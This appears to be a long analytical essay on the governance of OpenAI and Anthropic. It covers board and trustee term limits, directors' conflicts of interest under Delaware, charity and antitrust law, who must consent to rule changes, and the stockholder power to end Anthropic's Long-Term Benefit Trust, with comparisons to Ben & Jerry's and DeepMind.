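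A drawback of single long terms is that people who cannot be reappointed have less reason to work hard or behave well. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) compared Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors in their final term, and found that those who could stand again misappropriated 27% less public money. This is a strong reason not to make anyone unaccountable for a decade. It is weaker support for the Trust's current rule, because mayors seeking re-election answered to the public whose money they could have taken, while a trustee seeking renewal answers to other trustees.

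A single five-year term would be a better rule for the Trust, with one of the five seats opening to a new member each year. A trustee could then oppose her colleagues without risking her seat. If everyone served in full, the five trustees would average two and a half years' experience, almost twice what the current four have. The Trust would also need a way to remove a trustee for serious misconduct or neglect, with published reasons, since otherwise an unsuitable trustee could stay for five years.

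OpenAI has a different weakness, which is that its Foundation's directors may never face a renewal decision. Three-year terms with a nine-year limit would require one without forcing out directors still learning the job. The directors would still be judging one another, so publishing the reasons for each renewal after the first would help outsiders see whether the review was real.

Longer terms can't make people stay. A five-year term would probably not have kept Matheny, Christiano or Cuéllar, who all left within about seven months. The Trust could shorten vacancies by starting its search before a term ends and committing to fill any empty seat within, say, 90 days. Under that rule, Matheny's and Christiano's seats would have been filled by the summer of 2024, and five trustees instead of three could have chosen Hastings.

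## What counts as a conflict of interest?

Someone has a conflict of interest when another interest or duty could reasonably sway their judgment, even if they've done nothing wrong. The definition includes possible influence because outsiders can rarely tell afterwards what influenced a vote. Jason Matheny left Anthropic's Trust after three months to avoid conflicts with the RAND Corporation's policy work, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Several OpenAI directors have kept their seats despite closer ties. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, found that six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors that September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, though its report doesn't accuse any of them of voting for personal gain.

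### Four kinds of conflict and their remedies

A director who owns shares in the company gets richer as its value rises. Under ordinary company law, this is generally an advantage, because it gives directors the same goal as stockholders. On a board with a safety mandate, it is a source of bias, because delaying a dangerous model may cost the director money. Recusal does little to help, because almost every important decision affects the share price. A company can instead make directors disclose their shares or sell them (divestment), or limit how many directors may own any.

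A director's own firm may also do business with the company. If the two are negotiating a contract, the usual remedy works well. The director discloses the interest and leaves the discussion, and directors with no stake in the deal decide. This remedy is harder to apply when a decision affects the director's firm but isn't a deal with it. For example, a bank that runs its call centres on OpenAI's models has an interest in how much OpenAI charges for them, when it retires them and when it releases new ones.

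A director who also serves a rival learns one company's plans and can't forget them when advising the other. Recusal covers only particular discussions, but nearly everything a director hears may be useful to a competitor. The safest remedy is disqualification, which means giving up one of the two posts, as Reid Hoffman did when he left OpenAI's board in 2023. Serving a partner company can cause similar conflicts, because partners often become rivals.

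A person can also have a conflict of interest without gaining anything personally, if they owe duties to two organisations. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of the manufacturer UOP were also executives of its majority owner, Signal. They concluded, in a study using UOP's information, that buying the rest of UOP would be a good investment for Signal at up to $24 a share. UOP's other directors never saw the study, and Signal paid $21. Delaware's Supreme Court held that people on two boards owe each company their full loyalty. Recusal and separate lawyers for each board can help, but the surest remedy is to have fewer people on both boards.

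A director can have a conflict of interest when they owe duties to two organizations or groups. At OpenAI this applies to the nine directors who sit on both of its boards. At Anthropic it applies to Yasmin Razavi, who owes duties to the company and, as a partner at Spark Capital, to the investors in Spark's funds.

### What the law requires

In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporate code, the main provision on directors' conflicts. The old version only kept a conflicted deal from being automatically void, and judges could still examine whether it was fair. The new version also protects directors from damages and court orders if disinterested directors or stockholders approve the deal, or if it is proven fair. Directors who approve a deal must know the material facts, including their conflicted colleague's part in negotiating it. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee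 of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. Critics complained that the amendment made insiders' deals too hard to challenge.

A director is disinterested if she has no material interest in the decision and no material relationship with anyone who does. Avoiding a loss counts as an interest, but a gain that all stockholders share does not. Dario and Daniela Amodei together hold about 487 million Anthropic shares, according to figures in Financial Express. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before the listing, a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost them about $430 million on paper, or $86 million once they had given away 80% of their shares. Section 144 wouldn't treat this as a conflict, because every other stockholder would lose in proportion.

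The amended section also makes it harder to challenge directors of listed companies. If the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, courts presume that she is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Nasdaq's test is lenient about customers, whose executives fail it only if the customer's payments exceed 5% of the company's annual revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so a customer's executive would have failed the test only if the customer had spent more than about $650 million that year. Anthropic's directors have been able to benefit from the presumption since the company listed in November 2026, and OpenAI's could if it lists.

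Charity law is stricter about payments to insiders. Federal tax law bans most deals between a private foundation and its directors, even at a fair price. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation under tax law, so it faces a weaker rule against excessive benefits. If it paid a company owned by one of its directors $10 million for software worth $8 million, the director would have to return the extra $2 million and pay a $500,000 tax on it.

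California's law for charities applies when a charity makes a deal in which a director has a material financial interest. The director can defend the deal if the attorney general approves it, or if disinterested directors find that it is fair and that the charity could not reasonably have got better terms. The state also limits "interested persons" to 49% of a charity's board, or five people on a board of eleven. It defines them as people the charity has paid in the past year for services other than serving as a director, and their close relatives.

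Neither rule generally covers the OpenAI Foundation, because it is incorporated in Delaware. The 49% cap would probably make no difference even if it applied. It prevents a charity's own staff and contractors from filling its board, but none of the six ties that Not For Private Gain lists for OpenAI's directors involves payment by the charity, so none would make a director an interested person.

The federal Clayton Act of 1914 forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations, even if nobody has been harmed. It applies to companies with capital of more than roughly $50 million, and people who breach it usually just resign from one post. The ban has exemptions for small amounts of competition, including one for cases where the competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total sales. In 2025, OpenAI could therefore have sold more than $250 million of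 products that competed with a director's firm without triggering the ban.

### OpenAI's rules since 2019

OpenAI's clearest published rule dates from March 2019, when it created a subsidiary to raise money from investors. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary at any time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts to investors and employees. Hoffman was on the board, and OpenAI announced at the same time that his charitable foundation was among the first investors.

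The 2019 rule dealt with share ownership through a cap and mandatory recusal, but it applied only to stakes in OpenAI. It did not cover Adam D'Angelo's chat service, Poe, or the OpenAI customers that Hoffman's venture firm had funded. In 2023 OpenAI added that its independent directors held no equity in the company, and that Sam Altman's only interest was a small indirect one through a fund run by Y Combinator, the startup investor he once led.

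OpenAI had told the tax authorities since 2016 that anyone could ask to see its conflict-of-interest policy. Wired reported in January 2024 that it had asked for the policy and OpenAI had refused. Two months later, after the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced a stronger policy without detailing the changes.

The two attorneys general made conflict policies and an independent majority on the PBC's board conditions of the 2025 restructuring, though the board itself judges who is independent. They also required audit, compensation and nominating committees of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy or confirmed who sat on the committees, although Robin Vince was due to chair the audit committee. At many companies, the audit committee reviews deals with directors. If OpenAI's does too, Vince, who heads one of OpenAI's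 customers, would lead the review of his fellow directors' conflicts.

Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's 2019 cap survived, what the stronger policy requires or how often directors recuse themselves. The new policy may well be better than the old rule, but the old rule was public, so people could object if OpenAI broke it.

### Altman's outside investments

Altman has the most extensive outside interests of any OpenAI director. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that his stakes in more than 400 companies were worth at least $2.8 billion, and that some of those companies did business with OpenAI. In 2019, for example, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a startup he had invested in. Not For Private Gain names two other companies in his portfolio as OpenAI partners or suppliers: Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power, and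 Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life.

OpenAI's main reply is that other people make the decisions on deals where Altman has a conflict. When it agreed to license content from Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. When it built a biology model with Retro, it said Altman had not been directly involved. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, told the Journal that Altman had followed the company's policies and been transparent about his investments. In April 2025, Altman stepped down as chairman of the nuclear company Oklo, which wanted to be free to negotiate with OpenAI and other AI companies.

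These steps meet the ordinary legal standard, and the Reddit announcement was a good example of disclosure. But recusal works less well for a chief executive than for an outside director. The executive who negotiated with Reddit reported to Altman and would have known that Altman stood to gain from a deal. A board can reduce the problem by having the negotiators report to an independent director until the deal is done.

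Altman's outside investments may still give him a financial reason to hurry, even though, as OpenAI has pointed out, he has no direct equity in the company. An energy company that hopes to supply data centres gains if OpenAI keeps building them, and it could lose if the board slowed the training of new models. Approving each contract separately would not remove this interest.

Disclosure also depends on the person with the conflict. Helen Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI replied that his ownership was a temporary legal arrangement that gave him no financial interest, and it transferred control of the fund that spring. Even if that is right, the directors needed to know about the arrangement so that they could judge for themselves whether he stood to gain from it.

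### Customers, suppliers and a rival

Taylor is the chief executive of Sierra, which he co-founded in 2023. Sierra sells AI customer service agents built using OpenAI's models. He would clearly have to stay out of a decision on Sierra's contract, but the board also makes general decisions that affect Sierra, such as how to price models and whether OpenAI should sell customer service agents itself. Recusing himself from all of them would often leave OpenAI without its chair on important business questions, but taking part might lead Sierra's competitors to wonder whether OpenAI was treating them fairly. The Clayton Act would become relevant if OpenAI's competing sales grew beyond the exemptions.

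The banks that David Vélez and Vince run, Nubank and BNY, are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI's website has profiles of them. Not For Private Gain warned that this might create conflicts, and its report includes no reply from OpenAI or the two men. Taylor had presented their business experience as an advantage, telling reporters it would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", according to Dina.

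He has a point, because customers know how AI products fail in practice, and a bank that has suffered from an unreliable model may want more testing. Both banks are also large enough that OpenAI's decisions probably have little effect on their profits, so their ties are less worrying than Taylor's. Sierra's whole product depends on AI models, while Nubank and BNY could keep taking deposits without them.

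Two other directors on Not For Private Gain's list have an interest in the industry's growth. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through Poe. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, which will be worth more if developers keep training larger models.

Microsoft was a major investor, supplier and customer of OpenAI when it received a board observer seat in November 2023. Observers can't vote and generally owe the company no duty of loyalty, but they hear much of what directors hear. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made significant progress and that its own limited role was no longer necessary. Antitrust authorities were examining the partnership at the time. Later that month, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report.

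The Clayton Act mentions directors and officers but not observers. In January 2025, the two federal antitrust agencies argued in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit that companies could not use observers to get around the Act's ban. This reading is sensible because the law is meant partly to stop rivals from sharing plans, and an observer can pass on plans as easily as a director can.

### Christiano's two roles

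Paul Christiano advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced AI models. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, the Foundation announced that in his government post he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Federal criminal law already bars government employees from working on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. The recusal also covers evaluations of other companies' models, which makes sense because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI.

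This is the clearest recusal rule in any of the OpenAI cases, and it is public. However, it protects only the government's decisions, not OpenAI's. Christiano may know confidential information about rivals' models from his earlier government work, and he will have to keep it to himself while judging OpenAI's. The announcement also mentions no recusal at OpenAI, for instance when the Safety and Security Committee discusses how to respond to the government's test results. The arrangement has a drawback for the public too, because the government can no longer use one of its leading experts to evaluate models.

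### What "financially disinterested" means at Anthropic

Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested" and says it designed the Trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Its prospectus says, slightly more cautiously, that the Trust is "intended to operate" in this way. The rules for the Trust's own stock have become a little stricter. Morley and colleagues described the original Class T shares as carrying a very small financial claim, while the current share carries none.

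Anthropic's trustees receive no shares, but they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to the journalist Weinberg. This pay is better than stock because it doesn't rise when the company releases a profitable model, but it still gives trustees something to lose if their colleagues don't renew their one-year terms.

Anthropic's descriptions also leave open how the company would treat less direct interests. A trustee might run a charity that receives money from Anthropic, work for one of Anthropic's customers, or want to work for Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust for a job at the company. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee in order to get it, but any trustee who hopes for such a job has a financial interest in pleasing Anthropic. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before working there would greatly reduce that interest.

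The promise of financial disinterest covers the trustees but not the directors they choose. Anthropic created the Trust partly to counter the financial pressure on directors, yet under its published description of the Trust, every director the trustees appoint could own shares. The trustees can remove a director who puts the share price ahead of safety, but only if they notice that the director is doing so.

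If directors were banned from owning shares, good candidates might refuse to serve, and directors with no stake might care too little about keeping the company solvent. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the ban only to members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee.

Directors chosen by the Trust can also hold other jobs. Reed Hastings was Netflix's chairman and a director of Bloomberg when he joined Anthropic's board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). The Standard reports that he is now Anthropic's lead independent director. Narasimhan runs Novartis, so he would have the same kind of conflict as Vélez and Vince if Novartis bought AI services from Anthropic.

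### What a prospectus reveals

Federal securities rules require a company going public to disclose deals of more than $120,000 in which a director, executive, large stockholder or close relative has a material interest. The disclosure in a prospectus generally covers the last three financial years, and the company must also describe how it reviews such deals. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025, so the rule would cover his pay if it exceeded $120,000.

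Anthropic's prospectus also shows its close ties to its business partners. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, and make their own AI models. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses them. No Google or Amazon executive sits on Anthropic's board, which avoids the problem that Microsoft's observer created at OpenAI. But Anthropic would still face financial pressure, because it would owe the money even if it delayed a model whose revenue it needed to make these payments.

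OpenAI is private, so it doesn't have to publish its dealings with companies tied to its directors. If it goes public, it will probably have to disclose many of its dealings with companies in which Altman has invested, and perhaps those with Sierra, Nubank and BNY. But the disclosure rule applies to transactions, so it would not cover a decision, such as when to release a model, that helps a director's firm without involving a payment.

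### Voting to delay a model

Suppose a dual-board director of OpenAI also runs a software firm and owns a fifth of it. The firm has promised its customers a product that needs OpenAI's next model, and a three-month delay in the model's release would cost the firm $50 million in sales. OpenAI's safety staff then report that the model can help people attack power grids, and the PBC's board has to vote on whether to delay the release.

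| Rule | What it requires of her | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's section 144 | For a deal with her firm: disclosure, plus approval by disinterested directors or stockholders, or fair terms | A delay is not a deal with her firm, so the section may not apply |
| The safe harbour for PBC directors | To be informed and disinterested, or lose its protection | Only stockholders can sue, and they may be glad of an early release |
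| The PBC's duty on safety decisions | To consider only the mission | Nobody can see her real motive |
| Her duty to the charity | To put the charity's purpose first when acting for the Foundation | The rules on self-dealing look for a payment or a deal, and there is none |
| California's 49% cap | Nothing | Her firm's reliance on OpenAI doesn't make her an interested person |
| The Clayton Act | Nothing, unless her firm competes with OpenAI | Customers are outside the ban |
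| OpenAI's conflict policy | Unknown to the public | Outsiders can't check whether she followed it |

Her general duty of loyalty still applies, and a careful lawyer would tell her to disclose the interest and step aside. Her recusal might not change the outcome. If the other eight directors split evenly, the motion to delay the release fails five to four with her vote against it, and still fails on a four-to-four tie without her vote. The release can then go ahead unless it needs the board's approval or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halts it. If the motion had been to approve the release, the same tie would have stopped it.

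The board would have a bigger problem if many directors had to step aside. All six people on Not For Private Gain's list sit on the PBC's nine-member board. Their ties differ, and few would matter in a decision about one model. But if all six left the room, the remaining three (Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman) would be too few for the default quorum of five. The board would need to have delegated the decision to a committee in advance.

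OpenAI could deal with both problems by requiring a majority of disinterested directors, or a committee of them, to approve each major release. Its policy would also have to count a director as interested if her firm stood to gain or lose substantially from the timing of a release, even if no contract was at stake. A tied vote would then delay the release, and a director's recusal could no longer help the side her firm favoured.

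## Who must agree before the rules can change?

Most board reforms need votes from people they would hurt. A term limit removes long-serving directors, and a ban on owning shares costs directors money. OpenAI's nonprofit board had this problem before it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Its directors could not agree on whom to appoint because any new member might have shifted control. At OpenAI and Anthropic today, the most important changes also need the consent of other bodies, some of which include the same people.

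### A term limit on a seven-member board

Suppose three members of a seven-member board have served for more than nine years, and a colleague proposes a nine-year limit that takes effect at once. If the three vote against it to keep their seats, a majority requires all four of the other members, so one more opposing vote defeats the limit. If the rules require three-quarters of all members to agree, the limit needs six votes and can get at most four.

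| Members who would lose their seats | Most votes the limit can get | Majority rule (4 votes) | Three-quarters rule (6 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Passes even if two others object | Passes only if all six agree |
| 2 | 5 | Passes even if one other objects | Fails |
| 3 | 4 | Passes only if all four agree | Fails |
| 4 | 3 | Fails | Fails |

Boards adopt supermajority rules to stop a narrow majority from scrapping something important, such as a safety committee. But the same rule lets any two of the seven members keep their seats for as long as they like.

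Recusal helps only if the required share of votes is based on the members present. If the three affected members leave the meeting, the other four still make a quorum under Delaware's default rule, and three of them can pass the limit. A rule requiring three-quarters of the members present would also take three votes. A rule requiring three-quarters of all seven members would take six, so the four who remain could not pass the limit.

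The proposer could instead try to remove the three members one at a time. Each proposal would then threaten only one member, and the other six could pass it even under the three-quarters rule. However, the two who expect to be next have a strong reason to vote against the first proposal.

In a Delaware company with stockholders, a newly adopted term limit might not remove any director immediately. In *Kurz v. Holbrook* (2010), the Court of Chancery listed three ways a sitting director's service can end: a successor takes over, the director resigns, or someone with the power to remove the director does so. A term limit in the bylaws would therefore normally take effect at the next election.

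### Exemptions, phased limits and expiry dates

The easiest way to win consent for a term limit is to exempt everyone already in office. When Congress proposed a two-term limit for American presidents in 1947, it exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. In 1960, Dwight Eisenhower became the first president the limit stopped from running again.

Legislators have been less willing to limit themselves. In March 1995 the House of Representatives voted on several versions of a term limit for Congress. The version that counted past service got 135 votes. The most popular version, which ignored past service, got 227, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Nearly all the states that limited their legislators' terms in the 1990s did so through ballot measures proposed by citizens. Utah's legislature passed its own limit in 1994 and repealed it in 2003, before anyone had to leave office.

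Exempting sitting directors, or their past service, delays the effect of a term limit. If a nine-year limit covers only directors who join from 2027, nobody has to leave until 2036. If it covers everyone but counts service only from 2027, the whole board could have to leave together in 2036.

One compromise is to phase in the limit. The three long-serving members in the example might leave at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, longest-serving first, so the board would not lose all its most experienced members at once. The last to leave might prefer three certain years to the risk of a harsher rule later. If one of the three supports the plan, it can pass by majority even if one of the other four members objects. Under the three-quarters rule, however, two of the three would have to vote for their own departure.

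An expiry date, or sunset, changes who needs the votes. If a special power expires after seven years unless the board renews it, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Expiry dates work well for powers that people may come to abuse, but badly for safeguards. If a safety committee had an expiry date, its opponents could abolish it by blocking renewal.

In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose founders could keep special voting shares forever with companies whose special shares had an expiry date. Seven or more years after listing, the first group traded at a substantial discount to the second. The comparison concerns market value, not safety, and founders who accept an expiry date may differ in other ways too. Still, it suggests that founders' control becomes less useful over time.

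Anthropic's special Class T share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg noted. The other special share, Class F, has no fixed expiry date but ends when too few founders remain in Founder LLC, which depends largely on the founders themselves.

### What the OpenAI Foundation must approve

OpenAI Group PBC needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval for certain changes to its rules, as well as the usual votes by its own board and stockholders. Investors therefore cannot make these changes by themselves, however many shares they own. The Foundation can also veto major transactions, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, in which law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter summarize their paper on companies that let people without a financial stake overrule investors.

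The Foundation's approval is a weaker check on the directors. If the Foundation still has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the PBC's board, those nine can pass a change at the Foundation even if the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, object. But if four of the nine opposed the change, Kolter and Christiano could join them to defeat it six to five.

The Foundation's own rules may be easier to change because a nonprofit's board can usually amend its certificate by itself, but OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware limit that freedom. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change its 2025 agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

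A nine-year limit on the Foundation's directors would be fairly easy to pass now, because it would soon affect only Adam D'Angelo and perhaps Altman. Altman returned to the board in March 2024 after about four months away, so he has years left if the limit counts continuous service, but he has already passed nine years if it counts total service. Even if both men opposed the limit, it could pass with the votes of six of the nine other directors, which is a majority of the board.

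A cap on dual-board directors would be harder to pass. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so a cap of five would require four of them to give up a seat. If everyone knew which four, the other seven directors would lose nothing and could pass the cap. If the board left that choice for later, all nine would be at risk, and only Kolter and Christiano could support the cap without worrying about their own seats. *Resistance to Reform* (1991), by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, showed that when people can't tell beforehand whether they will gain or lose from a change, a majority may reject it even if it would benefit most of them.

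People often recommend adopting rules before anyone knows whom they will affect. That works when most of the people who could lose out haven't joined yet, as with a nine-year term limit on a new board. It can backfire when the rule will hurt some of the people voting on it.

### Who must agree at Anthropic?

The table covers both companies. Its entries on changing the Trust's powers follow a 2023 account by Morley and colleagues, a group that includes lawyers who designed the Trust for Anthropic.

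| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Group PBC's policies and guidelines | Its board |
| Listed changes to OpenAI Group PBC's rules | Its board and stockholders where the law requires, and the Foundation in writing |
| The OpenAI Foundation's certificate | By default its board, within the limits of its agreements with the attorneys general |
| Anthropic's policies and guidelines | Its board |
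| Ordinary changes to Anthropic's certificate | Its board and its stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| The Trust's powers, with the trustees' consent | The trustees and the stockholders |
| The Trust's powers, without the trustees' consent | A supermajority of stockholders |

Anthropic's founders can block any ordinary change that needs a stockholder vote. A nine-year term limit that counted past service could end Dario and Daniela Amodei's board service around 2030, since they helped found the company in 2021. The board could put such a limit in its guidelines, but a later board could waive it, and the founders' votes decide who fills the Amodeis' two seats. Putting the limit in the certificate of incorporation would need the founders' approval.

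The founders could probably also block changes that made the trustees more independent. A single five-year term, for example, would protect trustees from colleagues who wanted to push them out. If it counted as a material change to the Trust, both the trustees and the stockholders would have to approve it, so the people the Trust is meant to check would have a say in how secure its trustees are.

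In 2023, the trustees and Anthropic's directors could also change the Trust by agreement, without a stockholder vote. That option ended when the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, which had happened by April 2026. Ending it then made sense, because the trustees could otherwise have rewritten their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. In its prospectus, the company says the aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reported. Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission got hold of the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions call for directors to balance safety against other interests, so they would protect the public much less than a committed group of trustees could.

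### How large a majority can end the Trust?

Press reports have said that 85% of stockholders could end the Trust, but that figure predates the November 2026 listing and may be out of date. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says without giving a percentage that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. Morley and colleagues wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time, so even a figure that was right in 2023 may no longer hold.

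Earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate had further requirements. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate from Delaware in 2024. He reported on ailabwatch that changing the Trust's provisions required a special stockholder vote and approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, 75% means six votes, so two directors loyal to the Trust could have blocked such a change.

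loops read the certificate in force in October 2026 and found nothing in it that let stockholders override the Trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way of ending the Trust against the trustees' wishes must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

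These accounts can all be accurate. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares a separate vote on any change to the certificate that would harm its special rights, so the Trust has some protection against such changes. But the trust agreement could require the trustees to give up their share if enough stockholders demanded it. In that case, someone who read only the certificate would overestimate the Trust's protection.

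The founders' new voting power matters at least as much as the percentage required. When all seven founders agree, they control at least 55% of the general vote. If a vote to end the Trust were counted the same way, outside investors could not reach a supermajority without them. With 55%, the founders would need about 44% of the remaining votes to reach 75%, and about two-thirds of them to reach 85%.

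A vote on the Trust may not work that way, however, because it may also include employees' Class E shares. thezvi wrote that employees hold these almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right that employees and Anthropic's founders can together overrule the Trust, they can do so without outside investors' support.

### Failsafe or threat?

The Trust's designers called it a "modest experiment" and defended the stockholders' power as a "failsafe" against its trustees, a way to correct the Trust if it went wrong. They made correction easier in the early years, when nobody knew how trustees would behave, and harder later, when the technology would be more powerful. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it left the Trust least secure while it was becoming established.

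Stein-Perlman made the opposite case in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajority was and who held the shares. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google owned enough of the company, they might easily reach the threshold. They might never need to vote, because trustees who feared losing their powers could avoid upsetting them. He also thought Anthropic could easily publish the percentages, so he took its silence as a sign that they would look bad.

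Readers who replied to Stein-Perlman disagreed about the word "powerless". One pointed out that an American president still has power even though Congress can override a veto, and put the chance that investors could trivially stop the Trust from doing its main job at less than 5%. Another suggested that Anthropic might have kept the details quiet because they were strong and would alarm investors. Stein-Perlman objected mainly to the secrecy. He accepted that someone might need power over the Trust, and did not argue for giving it as much power as possible.

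His worry about Amazon and Google is weaker now because they hold non-voting shares. His broader worry is more serious if thezvi is right about the founders and employees. A trustee who wanted to stop a release that Dario Amodei supported would have to consider whether Amodei's co-founders and staff might end the Trust.

A reader also proposed counting votes by the square root of each person's shareholding, to give small shareholders more influence. Under that rule, an investor with a million shares would have 1,000 votes, while 100 employees with 10,000 shares each would have 10,000 votes in total. The reader recognised that large investors might evade the rule by splitting their shares among many companies. Class E shares also give employees extra influence, but employees may side with their chief executive, as nearly all of OpenAI's did in 2023.

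### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter think the power to end the Trust, which they call a "kill switch", is the best feature of Anthropic's design. They base much of their case on the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. For about two decades, the two sides resolved their conflicts in private.

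In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. They considered sales in the occupied Palestinian territories inconsistent with the company's values. Customers organised counterboycotts, and several American states together sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors sued, a federal judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled that December.

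The truce ended in November 2024, when the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking out about the war in Gaza. Unilever removed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, in 2025, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as a separate company called Magnum.

Later that month Magnum introduced a nine-year limit for the independent directors and other governance rules. Three directors lost their seats as a result, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, whom the term limit disqualified. Magnum presented the rules as an improvement in governance, while the other founder, Ben Cohen, called them a power grab. The directors disputed Magnum's right to impose them while their 2024 lawsuit was still before the court.

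Nine years is a reasonable limit, and the *UK Corporate Governance Code* uses the same figure to judge a director's independence. But Magnum, the owner, applied the limit to past service, which immediately removed its most prominent critic from the board. The independent directors could choose their own successors, but this gave them little protection once Magnum claimed the power to decide who was eligible. A self-perpetuating board needs to control the eligibility rules as well as appointments.

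### Does the kill switch make Anthropic safer?

Fried and Reiter call what happened at Ben & Jerry's after 2021 "double trouble". The directors hurt investors and also brought about what they had tried to prevent, since the licensee can now sell in the territories forever. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his job. They conclude that people who can overrule investors may do too much as well as too little.

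Anthropic's trustees are expected to avoid such extreme action because they know that investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it has chosen. Fried told Gioino that trustees could still push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He acknowledged that nobody had tested the arrangement under pressure. He also noted that even when it works, it can slow a fast-moving business, because management needs the agreement of the Trust or its directors for some decisions.

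The ice cream dispute probably hurt Unilever's share price, but it can't account for the whole fall after the 2021 announcement. Gioino reported that the shares fell 8% in the week after the announcement and that the company lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in value over the following months. Unilever also warned investors about rising costs that week, and its unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business became public the following January.

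The argument also depends on very few cases. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies that have let people without a financial stake overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both experienced OpenAI's crisis directly, chose not to use such an arrangement at the companies they founded. Their choice is some evidence against the arrangement, but founders have other reasons to want full control.

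Neither failure clearly shows that a kill switch, meaning a formal way to remove the directors, would have helped. OpenAI's directors backed down within five days without one because staff threatened to leave. Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors in about a year. A kill switch might have been faster and cheaper for investors, but the ice cream would still have been sold in the Palestinian territories.

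The power to end the Trust threatens a safety mandate mainly because it is most tempting to use when the Trust is doing its job. If trustees blocked a dangerous but profitable model, the people losing money would have the strongest reason to end the Trust, whereas investors might leave lazy trustees alone. A high voting threshold reduces this threat, but founders who already control most of the votes can meet it more easily than anyone else.

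A waiting period would be a better compromise. Stockholders could keep the power to end the Trust, but the decision would take effect only after, say, a year, and the company would have to publish the trustees' objections. Investors could still protect themselves from reckless trustees over the long run, but they could not remove trustees in the middle of a dispute over one release, and employees and the public would have time to respond.

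### Google's refusal to free DeepMind

Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to create an ethics board, but never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's founders later sought a more independent legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control powerful AI. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had spent years negotiating with Google and had considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups.

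Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting DeepMind the independence it wanted. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned DeepMind and had no obligation to give up control. Google had paid for DeepMind's research for years, and Alphabet had written off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and brought it closer to Google's products.

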